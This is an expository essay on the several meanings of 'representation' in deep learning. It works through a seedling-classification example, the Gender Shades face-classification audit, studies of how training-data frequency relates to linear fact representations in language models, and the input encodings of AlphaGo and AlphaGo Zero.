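# What "representation" means in deep learning

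## Five things called "representation"

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. These networks are programs made of simple numerical units, and a training procedure adjusts their settings until they fit a body of data. Image classifiers, language models and the strongest Go programs all work this way. Researchers in the field use the word "representation" for at least five things. It can mean the range of cases in a data set, the numbers a designer uses to encode each case, or the numbers a trained network computes on the way to its answer. In a stricter sense, it means a state inside the network that stands for something outside it. Scientists also sometimes use it for the whole trained model, taken as a model of some part of the world. These senses are related, and one paper often uses several, but a claim that is true in one sense can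 be false in another.

The word is confusing partly because it came from several disciplines. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) points out that research on representation developed separately in machine learning, the philosophy of science and neuroscience. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, adds that philosophers and neuroscientists had already mixed up different notions before AI researchers adopted the word from them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) says that machine learning practitioners apply the term so freely that it no longer picks out any theoretically useful class of things.

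### Cases and their encoding

A small example can illustrate all five senses. Suppose a botanist maps the seedlings around a tree. One species comes up two metres from the trunk and another five metres from it, so they form two rings on the map with the tree at the centre. The botanist wants a network that predicts a seedling's species from its position.

The word "representation" already has a use in data collection, the first stage of the work. If the botanist walked only the north side of the tree, seedlings on the south side are poorly represented in the data. This sense of the word refers to data coverage, which means which cases the collection contains and how often. The person who collects the data determines its coverage, which can be described completely before any network exists.

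Next the botanist has to turn each case into numbers. One choice is metres east and metres north of the trunk, which gives (3, 4) for a certain outer seedling. Another is distance and compass bearing. A representation in this sense is the input encoding, the form a designer picks for the data. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) uses the word this way when it opens by observing that machine learning methods depend heavily on the "choice of data representation (or features)".

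The choice of representation affects whether a simple classifier can succeed. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. On a map, this means drawing a straight line and assigning one species to each side. With east and north coordinates, no straight line separates the species, because any line that has the outer seedlings at (5, 0) and (−5, 0) on one side also has the inner seedling at (2, 0) on that side. Suppose the botanist instead recodes each position as its distance from the trunk. The seedling at (3, 4) becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5, as does every other outer seedling, while every inner one becomes 2, so a single threshold at 3.5 sorts them without error. The recoding discards direction, so (3, 4), (−5, 0) and (0, −5) are now the same number, but it leaves the distance in a form that a very simple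 procedure can use.

Turcotte's course notebook *Circular Separability* (2025) runs this example on 1,200 computer-generated points in two noisy rings. It uses squared distance, which works as well as distance and avoids the square root, and a fitted threshold of 0.545 separates the classes. The notebook then tries the same recoding on a second data set, where distance from the centre is useless because a point's class depends on whether its two coordinates have the same sign. The hand-made feature worked on the rings because Turcotte could see them and knew what to compute.

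For most of the field's history, progress depended on people supplying that kind of knowledge. In their review of the field, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recall that for decades engineers with expertise in a domain had to design a "feature extractor" by hand before a learning program could use images or sound. They give the example of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks much like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses can differ in nearly every pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds can be almost identical. A linear classifier that works on raw pixels cannot group the dogs together and exclude the wolf. A person or a program has to recode the picture first, and a person cannot find the equivalent of distance from the trunk by looking at a plot with a million pixel dimensions.

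### What the hidden layers compute

A neural network does the recoding itself. It consists of layers, each a set of units. A unit multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The function's output is the unit's activation. The most popular function, according to LeCun and colleagues, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps the sum if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Layers between the input and output are called hidden layers.

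Training sets the network's weights. A program feeds the network a few labelled cases and measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After many rounds, the designers test the network on cases they held back. They choose the number of layers, the non-linear function, the measure of error and the training data, but not the weights, so they don't choose what the hidden units respond to.

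Four hidden units are enough to classify the seedlings. If *x* is metres east and *y* is metres north, the units compute max(0, *x*), max(0, −*x*), max(0, *y*) and max(0, −*y*), which are the seedling's distances east, west, north and south, or zero where a direction does not apply. The output unit adds the four activations and gives "outer species" if the total exceeds 4. A seedling at (3, 4) in the outer ring produces (3, 0, 4, 0), which totals 7, and one at (1.2, 1.6) in the inner ring produces (1.2, 0, 1.6, 0), which totals 2.8. The total stays between 5 and about 7.1 on the outer ring and between 2 and about 2.8 on the inner ring, so the threshold classifies every seedling correctly. The total is the distance someone would walk to the seedling on a grid of streets, which roughly tracks the straight-line distance but is a different quantity.

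Those weights are convenient for arithmetic, and training might well produce others. Turcotte trained a network with two hidden layers of four units on only the two coordinates of each point, and it classified every training and held-out point correctly. According to the notebook, the boundary between the classes is a chain of straight segments when the units are ReLUs, much as the street-grid total would suggest. The same code, retrained on the data set where the distance feature had failed, classified 99.5 percent of held-out points correctly, without anyone having to think of a new feature.

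The list (3, 0, 4, 0) is a representation in a third sense, the learned representation, which is the vector of activations that a network computes from an input at some layer. Bengio and colleagues also use the word this way, a few pages after using it for the designer's choice of features. They write that the representation of an input is "precisely the pattern of activation", meaning which units respond and how strongly. They stress how many inputs such a pattern can distinguish. If each unit stands for one group of inputs, *N* units can distinguish only *N* groups. If the units can be on or off in any combination, they can distinguish up to 2ᴺ, because each unit helps describe many different inputs. This is called a distributed representation.

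The two texts that fixed the vocabulary define representation learning slightly differently. LeCun and colleagues emphasize that the machine finds the representations itself. They define representation learning as a set of methods that lets a machine take in raw data and "automatically discover the representations needed for detection or classification". Bengio and colleagues emphasize what the representations are useful for. For them, the aim is to learn representations from which a classifier or another predictor can more easily "extract useful information". Both texts were written when hand-made features were quickly losing ground. Bengio and colleagues report that a deep network had just cut the error rate on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, from 26.1 to 15.3 percent. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton contrast representation learning with an older programme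 in AI, in which people wrote down both the symbols and the rules for reasoning with them.

"Raw" data still reflects human decisions, such as the choice of pixels, or of metres east and north. In language models, a single component involves both encoding and learning. Designers settle on a list of tokens, which are chunks of text such as words or parts of words, and the model receives each token as a number. During training, the model learns a vector for each number from the data, called an embedding.

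A choice made at one stage can hide or expose a fault from another. When the botanist surveys only the north side, the unit for metres south outputs zero on every training case. A ReLU unit that is never active never has its weights adjusted, so the weight connecting this unit to the total keeps its arbitrary starting value. For a southern seedling at (0, −5), the other three units output zero, so the total depends on that untrained weight. If the weight is near zero, the network assigns an outer seedling to the inner species. If the botanist had supplied distance instead of coordinates, the same gap in coverage would have done no harm, because (0, −5) would become 5, like the other outer seedlings.

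### Standing for something

In a fourth sense, a representation is a state of the network that is *about* something. The first three senses (a selection of cases, a notation and a vector) don't require this. According to *Representation in large language models*, a system gathers information about features of its surroundings, forms internal proxies for those features, and operates on the proxies to decide what to do. The proxies need not be conscious, so a map of a maze in a rat's brain would qualify.

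Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for people who study the insides of AI systems, defines the vehicle as the thing inside the network that does the representing, such as a unit's activation or a direction in activation space, and the content as the thing outside that it represents. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. The essay's main complaint is about the word "feature", which one well-known paper uses mostly for parts of a network, connected by weights, but occasionally for properties of the thing in the picture, such as a dog's head. When somebody reports having found "a dog-head feature", the finding could concern either where in the network something happens or what that something stands for.

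In the seedling network, the total that reaches the output unit is a candidate vehicle, but its content is harder to determine. The evidence supports the claim that the network computes something that tells the rings apart. A new seedling at (2.4, 2.4), in the empty band between the rings, counts against the stronger claim that the network represents distance from the trunk. The seedling's distance is about 3.4, so the botanist's threshold of 3.5 puts it with the inner species. The network's total is 4.8, well above its threshold of 4, so the network puts it with the outer species. Training could not favour one quantity over the other, because both gave the same classification for every case in the survey.

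*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) distinguishes this philosophical sense from the engineering one, in which a representation is an internal encoding of data that a model can operate on. Landau and Keren accept the engineering usage, but the philosophical sense has to allow for error. Suppose a state normally occurs when a dog is in view, and one evening a horse in bad light triggers it. Calling this a mistake assumes that the state still means "dog" while a horse is causing it. If the state simply meant whatever causes it, it would mean "dog, or horse in bad light" and could never be wrong. Training produces the vehicle, the state that carries the content, but philosophers still disagree about whether causes, history, use or something else fixes that content.

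Senses three and four concern the inside of a network, but scientists also call a whole trained network a representation of its target, the way a scale model represents a bridge. Duede calls this the relational conception and contrasts it with the functional one, on which a representation is a pattern of activation that plays a functional role inside the system. He argues that trained networks do represent their targets because people take the numbers at the input and output layers to denote states of a real system (metres east, metres north, species), and that this is enough to make the whole network a model *of* that system.

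Models also differ in how much of their detail corresponds to the target. In an ordinary linear regression, nearly every term corresponds to something in the world. Duede puts lattice gas automata at the other extreme. In these models, imaginary particles hop about a grid in discrete time steps. Physicists have used them to reproduce the large-scale flow of fluids, though no fluid is built like that. Duede concludes that the evidence places deep networks at this idealized end, and that we can't assume in general that their hidden units and weights correspond to parts of the target. The seedling network fits his description, since it may predict species perfectly while containing nothing that corresponds to seed dispersal, shade or roots, which presumably cause the rings.

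Sullivan (2023), in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, similarly compares machine learning models with the highly idealized toy models that scientists already learn from. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that scientists can learn from toy models because they have agreed ways of interpreting the parts, and that no such practice exists for a general-purpose network fitted to whatever data is at hand. Scientists calculate predictions with such a network without reasoning about anything in between. He thinks examining the activations does not solve this, because it explains the network and may leave the target no better understood. He allows an exception where theory shapes the architecture. If the botanist had grounds to think that seeds scatter equally in all directions, and built a network whose output could depend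 only on distance, the design would encode a claim about the tree. On Kieval's account, whether a trained model represents its target depends partly on how scientists built it, so two networks with equally good predictions can differ in whether they represent the target.

### Information, format and use

Even when we separate these senses, the claim that a hidden layer "represents" something can rest on very different evidence. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possibilities by four aspects: whether an internal state carries information about a thing, whether that information is useful, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it.

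A state carries information about something if the two are statistically dependent. This condition is easy to meet. The four activations and the raw coordinates both carry information about a seedling's species. So does the east coordinate alone, since a seedling four metres east of the trunk must belong to the outer ring.

Which information is useful depends on the task. A seedling's distance from the tree helps the botanist tell the species apart, but its direction from the tree doesn't. Direction would be useful if the botanist wanted to know which seedlings get the morning sun, and distance would matter much less.

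Format concerns what a later process can do with the information. Grosse (2013), in *What is representation learning?*, traces the idea to the vision scientist David Marr, for whom a representation makes certain information explicit so that an algorithm can operate on it. Marr's example was numerals. Arabic and Roman numerals name the same numbers, but only Arabic numerals let a person add column by column. Similarly, a seedling's raw coordinates determine its species, but a linear classifier cannot recover the species from them. Recovering it from the four activations takes only one addition and a threshold. Baker and colleagues make the same point about the eye. Signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process them further before a simple readout could recover it. Processing cannot add information about the input, but it can make more of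 that information available to a simple readout.

Researchers usually test for format with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. To test for use, they need an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations made to see whether the output changes as expected. In the seedling network, a linear probe can recover how far east or west a seedling lies perfectly, because the first activation minus the second is exactly the east coordinate. Swapping those two activations, so that (3, 0, 4, 0) becomes (0, 3, 4, 0), changes the probe's reading from three metres east to three metres west, but the total is still 7 and the output is unchanged. The network does not use the distinction between east and west, even though a linear probe can read it. Setting the third activation to zero, however, reduces the total to 3 and changes the output from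 the outer species to the inner one. A successful probe therefore shows that a readout of that kind can recover the information, but not whether the network uses it.

Larger networks also contain such surplus information. Baker and colleagues cite an image classifier trained only to name an object's category. A linear probe could read the object's pose from the middle layers, but not from the input or output layer, even though pose was irrelevant to the category.

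They use the four aspects to define three levels at which people work with the concept. At Level 1, representations as information, any non-constant function of the data counts, so hidden activations represent the input simply because the network computed them from it. People in machine learning often use the term this way. At Level 2, representations as usable, the information must be relevant to some goal and in a format that something could exploit. Linear probes are the typical tool for testing this. At Level 3, representations as used, a representation must play a causal role in what the system goes on to do, and showing this requires interventions or careful inference from behaviour.

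The levels differ in how they account for error. Suppose the botanist misreads the tape and enters an inner seedling as (3, 4). At Level 1, nothing has gone wrong, because the activations depend on the entry as usual. At Level 2, the state falls short of the standard set by the task, which is to name the species. At Level 3, we can identify which state led to the wrong answer and how it did so. The total came to 7, which pushed the output over its threshold.

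Baker and colleagues stress that the levels are not a ranking. Level 2 depends on the researcher's assumptions about what the task is and what kind of readout is fair, and it cannot settle disputes about either. Level 3 requires causal evidence, which is hard to get from brains, and even good causal evidence can leave the content open. Biologists have known for decades that one region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and makes the frog snap at prey, but they still debate whether its activity means "food" or "small moving thing". Level 3 also excludes states that are not in use yet. An engineer who reuses a trained network for a new purpose needs the right information in a usable format, whatever the original network did with it. For example, the unused east and west activations would work very well for predicting morning sun.

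In a small, informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, the collaborators asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. Answers covered the whole range. Some people placed their thinking a level above their published claims, and nobody reported the reverse.

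## Faces and facts: what is in the training data

Researchers can probe or alter a network's activations only after training, and much of what they find depends on the examples people gathered to train it. When critics say that a group or a subject is "poorly represented", they may mean any of three things.

### Shares, matches and portrayals

People who call a group underrepresented in a data set may mean that its share is small, such as 50 of 1,000 photographs, or 5 percent. They may instead mean that its share doesn't match its share of the population the data should stand for. Five percent matches a population in which one person in twenty belongs to the group, but is well below the group's share where one in three does.

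*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the idea that a sample should match its population to the 1890s, when the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed surveying an "approximate miniature" of a population instead of counting everyone. People also use "representative" to mean typical, or covering every kind of case, and these meanings can conflict. With only 50 photographs of the group, a network may have too little to learn from and make more errors on its members, even if the sample matches the population exactly. Collecting 500 photographs of the group and 500 of everyone else eases that problem but loses the match, though a designer could call either dataset representative.

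Whether a sample is representative also depends on what it is supposed to match. Engineers usually test a network on cases held back at random from the collection that supplied its training data. Chasalow and Levy warn that such a test set is representative of the collection, which may be quite unlike the people the system will be used on. No sample can match a population in every respect, so somebody has to decide which respects count.

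Researchers use the term "representational harm" for the damage a system does through how its outputs portray people. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines this harm as occurring when an output helps to entrench a harmful social hierarchy, and describes three kinds of such output. Stereotyping presents the members of a group as alike, as different from other people, and as rightly characterized by some trait. Demeaning lowers a group's status by setting it apart, for instance as deviant or childish. Erasure treats a social hierarchy as simpler than it is, for instance by denying that a group exists.

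Collecting more examples of a group may not improve how the group is portrayed. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites a program that solved analogies using word2vec, a well-known set of learned word vectors. The program completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Ordinary text mentions women constantly, so the problem came from the words around those mentions.

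### The Gender Shades audit

Buolamwini and Gebru's own study was about coverage and errors. In 2017 they examined commercial systems that labelled a face as male or female. Researchers compare such systems on benchmarks, which are standard collections of labelled photographs, so Buolamwini and Gebru first checked whose faces the benchmarks contained. They classified the faces by skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and called the first three steps lighter and the last three darker. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories vary between countries and each includes a wide range of skin tones.

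The US government released one of the benchmarks, IJB-A, in 2015, and its makers meant it to be geographically diverse. Of its 500 public figures, 79.6 percent had lighter skin and only 4.4 percent were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a benchmark with more than 2,000 people, the shares were 86.2 and 7.4 percent. When a group is this small, the overall error rate can hide a serious fault. If a system misclassified a third of the darker-skinned women in IJB-A and nobody else, its overall error rate would be only about 1.5 percent.

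Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set called the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and their websites have photographs of known people in consistent poses. The set is 21.3 percent darker-skinned women, 25.0 percent darker-skinned men, 23.3 percent lighter-skinned women and 30.3 percent lighter-skinned men. These proportions don't match any country's population, but the purpose of the set is to include enough faces from each group to calculate a separate error rate.

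They ran the portraits through systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The percentages of faces that each system misclassified were:

| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

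Darker-skinned women accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the mistakes, depending on the system. Poor photographs could have caused this, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where portraits of lighter- and darker-skinned members came from the same source and were of consistently good quality. The pattern held, and every face that Microsoft's system got wrong there belonged to a darker-skinned woman.

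Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). By then all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's system, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4 percent of the darker-skinned women.

Gender Shades makes it plausible that unbalanced training data causes unequal errors. People often cite it as proof, but the audit could not test this explanation because the companies did not describe their training data in their documentation. The skew in two public benchmarks is only weak evidence about private collections. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin tone itself might not be fully responsible, because it may correlate with facial shapes, or ways of displaying gender, that were rarer in the training data. The later improvement shows that better performance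 on these portraits was possible, but not how much of it came from new data rather than other changes.

The audit also had no access to activations, so it could not show why Face++ misclassified about a third of the darker-skinned women and almost none of the darker-skinned men. The hidden layers may have failed to separate women from men in this group. They may also have separated them well, but the final threshold was wrong for these faces and most doubtful cases were labeled "male". Customers could not change the threshold, which each company had fixed. A probe on the hidden layers could have distinguished these explanations, because in the second case it would have predicted the correct label for faces that the full system misclassified. The remedies differ too, since moving a threshold takes much less work than collecting faces and retraining.

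### Counting facts in a language model's training text

Researchers can examine both the training data and the activations of some language models. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, publishes the training text for its OLMo models, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used OLMo to test whether the amount of text about a fact predicts how the network represents it. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. The facts covered about 10,500 subjects and objects across some two dozen relations, from countries' capitals to the mothers of famous people.

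A language model receives its training text in sequences of fixed length. Merullo and colleagues counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same sequence, and they searched about two trillion tokens this way. They did not have the exact sequences for the older model GPT-J, so they counted within whole documents instead. Either count is a stand-in for how often the text states the fact. A travel article can mention France and Paris without saying that one is the capital of the other. A search by name also misses indirect mentions. An article about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo" or just "the team", as Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) point out in *LMEnt*.

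While processing "Miles Davis plays the", a model computes a vector *s* for the name in a middle layer and a vector *o* in its last layer, which determines the next token, "trumpet". The relation passes the test of form, and counts as linear, if one simple formula, *o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*, can replace the many non-linear steps between *s* and *o* for nearly every musician. *W* is a table of numbers and *b* is a fixed vector. To obtain *W*, the researchers took eight musicians and calculated, for each, how much every number in *o* would change if each number in *s* changed slightly. They averaged the eight tables, then chose *b* so that the formula gave the right *o* on average. They therefore derived the formula from the model's own computation instead of training it on correct answers, as they would an ordinary probe.

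They scored the formula in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the formula gives the same token as the full model. Causality is the share of edits to a subject's vector that produce the intended answer. To change the answer for Miles Davis to "guitar", for example, the researchers run the formula backwards to find how *s* would have to change, make that change to his vector, and let the rest of the model run. They relied mainly on causality, because a barely trained model that gives the same answer to everything can look faithful.

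Causality rose with the average number of co-occurrences. Across relations and checkpoints, the correlation was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Causality's correlation was 0.66 with the subjects' own frequency and 0.59 with the objects'. Average causality passed 0.9 once a relation's subject-object pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times each in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, about 2,000 times in GPT-J and about 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights.) The point in training at which a relation reached its threshold made little difference. Some relations were already linear at the first checkpoint tested, after 41 billion of the two trillion tokens.

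A model can answer correctly about a relation that falls below the threshold. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. Given a few examples in the prompt, the larger OLMo named the constellation correctly 84 percent of the time, but causality was only 44 percent. The model had the facts in some form that one linear formula does not capture, and Merullo and colleagues leave open what that form is.

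They also used the faithfulness and causality scores to estimate how often a term occurred in the training text, by fitting a statistical model to the scores. For objects in relations left out of the fitting, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70 percent of the time. When they fitted the statistical model on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, the figure was 65 percent, against 42 percent for estimates based on GPT-J's output probabilities and accuracy. Estimates of how often a subject and object occurred *together* were barely better than guessing the average.

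Individual estimates could be far off. The name "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text. The estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's, although Diana is the answer to both. The method may help show roughly what a developer put into a closed data set, but it cannot establish that a particular text was there.

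### Other predictors, and experiments on the data

All of this evidence is correlational. Merullo and colleagues say they cannot claim that frequency causes the linear form, because a proper test would require retraining large models on altered text. Common facts also differ from rare ones in other ways, and work from 2026 has begun to separate some of these differences.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 relations in a newer OLMo model. Faithfulness had a correlation of only 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with object frequency. It correlated more strongly, at 0.74, with a measure that didn't use the relation. To compute this measure, the researchers put each name into the neutral phrase "is known for", estimated from the name's vector which words the model was likely to produce next, and checked how highly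 the model's eventual answer ranked among them. They concluded that a relation tends to be linear when the subject's name already makes the answer likely. When the model wrote freely about a city, it mentioned the country 96 percent of the time, and that relation was highly linear, whereas it mentioned a person's father 11 percent of the time, and that relation was hardly linear.

Rohweder and colleagues used faithfulness instead of causality, counted co-occurrence within whole documents and ranked the relations before correlating them, so their lower figure for co-occurrence does not refute the earlier one. Their explanation also leaves room for frequency, since the training text presumably determines what a name evokes. Such measurements are fragile. Two relations with years as answers at first received perfect scores because the model and the formula both produced a blank space before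 the year. Leaving that mistake in would have cut the main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) examines 70 relations across eleven models, including relations that a model recalls equally well although only some are linearly readable. After further training, a new relation built on an old one generalized better if the old one had been linear. The advantage remained after the researchers controlled for recall and for how often the subjects occurred, so measuring accuracy or counting occurrences can't replace checking whether a relation is linearly readable.

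Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They trained small models from scratch and asked them which of two countries was larger. OLMo-2's training text mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, although Brazil has about fifteen times the area. Early in training, the models tended to pick whichever country had appeared more often in their training text. Many then went through a phase of picking by position in the question, and those with enough relevant examples later learned to compare areas. When the researchers evened out how often each country appeared, the early preference for frequently mentioned countries weakened and the models learned to compare areas sooner. Evening out the mentions also changed the topics of the text, which may have contributed. The experiment is good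 evidence that frequency can cause a shortcut, but it measured answers and not activations, so the cause of the linear form is still unknown.

Editing the text about particular facts also gives only a partial answer. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) altered documents where a fact's subject and object appeared together, then retrained a model on the altered text. Their findings supported a link between co-occurrence and learning, but the documents they could identify did not fully account for what the model had learned. One reason may be that a word's vector depends on many other words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that regular arrangements of learned vectors survive large changes to the co-occurrence counts, and attributes this to the combined effect of many words.

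Researchers can therefore use data coverage to form expectations about a network. If a fact is common in the training text, they can expect a large enough model to hold it in a form that a linear formula can read and an edit can change. If the fact is rare, the model may lack it, rely on a shortcut, or hold it in another form, and only tests on the model can show which. Expectations are looser for faces because nobody has published the companies' counts or a threshold like the one for OLMo. A count of darker-skinned women in the training data would have given researchers good reason to look for errors, but it would not have let them predict the error rate or locate the source.

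Coverage also doesn't show whether what the network learned is true. "Sydney" and "Australia" co-occur very often, and the count would be the same whether the sentences called Sydney the capital or denied it. The test for linear form doesn't measure truth either. Merullo and colleagues could derive the formula just as well from examples that the model got wrong.

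## Go: features written by programmers and features learned from play

Before training starts, people choose how to encode the input as well as a set of cases. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaGo Zero, programs for the board game Go built by the AI company DeepMind, received very different encodings of the same positions. Ordinary code supplied AlphaGo's networks with tactical facts about each position, while AlphaGo Zero's network received little more than the locations of the stones.

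In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Adjacent stones of one colour form a chain. The empty points next to a chain are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole chain comes off the board. Beginners soon learn to count liberties to see which stones are in danger.

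### Forty-eight planes and seventeen

AlphaGo's policy network outputs a probability for each possible next move. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, list its inputs, which are 48 planes. Each plane is a grid of ones and zeros the size of the board. A smaller board is enough to show what they contain. Here Black (●) is about to move against White (○):

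| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | · | · | · | · | · |
| **4** | · | · | ● | ● | · |
| **3** | · | ● | ○ | ○ | ● |
| **2** | · | · | ● | · | · |
| **1** | · | · | · | · | · |

Three planes mark the player's own stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points. Another eight record how many turns ago each stone was played. Eight more record how many liberties each chain has. The "one liberty" plane has ones at C3 and D3, because the White chain there has only one liberty, at D2, and the "two liberties" plane has a one at E3. The last plane in this group marks chains with eight or more liberties. Other planes describe possible moves. One marks D2 as a point where Black would capture two stones. Another marks D2 as a move that would leave Black's new chain with six liberties, since the capture empties C3 and D3.

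Two planes concern ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a chain across the board, repeatedly cutting it from two liberties to one, until the chain reaches the edge or a stone that helps it escape. If it were White's turn and White played D2 to save the chain, the chain would have two liberties, D1 and E2. Black would then play E2, White D1 and Black C1, leaving only the liberty at E1, where another white stone would not help. The "ladder escape" plane would therefore have a zero at D2. AlphaGo's code searched through such sequences in advance and gave the network the result.

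*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, whose network receives 17 planes. Eight mark the current player's stones in the present position and the previous seven, and eight mark the opponent's. The last plane is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is. On the small board, one plane would mark the five black stones and another the two white ones, and no plane would single out D2. The input includes the history because the rules forbid repeating a position, and the colour because White receives extra points for moving second. DeepMind's announcement (2017) describes the input more simply, as only the black and white stones.

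AlphaGo Zero's designers still supplied the rules. The program looks ahead by simulating sequences of moves, and the simulation code has to find chains without liberties to remove them, but it does not pass its liberty counts to the network.

### How much the coded features helped

Silver and colleagues tested what AlphaGo gained from its extra planes by training the policy network on fewer of them and scoring each version on how often it predicted a strong amateur's move. At the size used in AlphaGo's matches, the network was right 55.4 percent of the time with all 48 planes and 54.7 percent with the first 12, which cover the stones and the recent moves. Adding the eight liberty planes to those 12 left the score at 54.7 percent but improved play. Without lookahead, the 12-plane network won 30 percent of its games against the 48-plane network, and the version with liberty planes won 38 percent.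 The paper's main text gives a larger gap in prediction accuracy, 57.0 against 55.7 percent, but it compares networks of different sizes.

AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than any earlier version. The programs' ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, were:

| Program | Network input | Source of training games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Hand-designed features | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
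| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Hand-designed features | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Hand-designed features | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 17 planes | Self-play only | 5,185 |

After three days of training, Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. But much more than the input had changed. Zero used a newer type of network, and it used one network instead of two to choose moves and predict the winner. When Silver and colleagues tested these changes separately, each added about 600 Elo points. Zero's search also dropped rollouts, in which AlphaGo had used a much simpler policy to play positions out quickly to the end of the game.

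AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it shared Zero's network architecture and learning algorithm, but it used hand-designed features and rollouts and began by learning from human games. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. A program can therefore reach the highest level without hand-coded liberties. The match does not establish that leaving them out made Zero stronger, because Zero also did without the human games and the rollouts.

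### Two meanings of "the program represents liberties"

AlphaGo represents liberties in its input encoding, as anyone can confirm by reading the list of inputs. A programmer wrote the procedure that counts them, and it gives the right count for every chain, however unusual its shape. Training determined only what the network did with the count.

For AlphaGo Zero, the same sentence is a hypothesis about activations. It is trivially true in the weakest sense distinguished by Baker and colleagues, since the stones on the board determine every liberty count. The network's design does not imply the more interesting claims that some hidden layer makes the count easy to read, or that the choice of move depends on it. The network is convolutional, so each unit combines the previous layer's outputs from a three-by-three patch of the board. Information about a liberty at one end of a long chain therefore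 needs many layers to reach the other end. Training rewarded predicting the winner and the moves that the search preferred, not counting liberties correctly, so any internal quantity that served those predictions equally well would have been enough.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero discovered capturing races, standard corner sequences, and much else that human players study. It mastered ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn them early and AlphaGo's code had included them from the start. These observations are only indirect evidence of what the network's layers contain, because they concern the whole program, including its search.

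### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero applies Zero's method to several games, and its chess network learned entirely from self-play. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik to search that network for human concepts, the most thorough such search in a network of this family.

The researchers defined a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complex ones score how freely the pieces can move or how safe the king is. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation consists of hand-written functions, and the researchers coded another 116 themselves. AlphaGo had received hand-written features as input, but here the researchers used them for measurement.

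The researchers computed each concept for about 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the network's activations on the same positions. For each layer, they then trained a linear probe on its 16,384 activations. A penalty on large weights pushed most of them to zero, so that the probe relied on few activations. On positions held back from training, they scored the probe as

*r*² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

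A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. A probe whose squared errors add up to a quarter of those from guessing the average scores 0.75.

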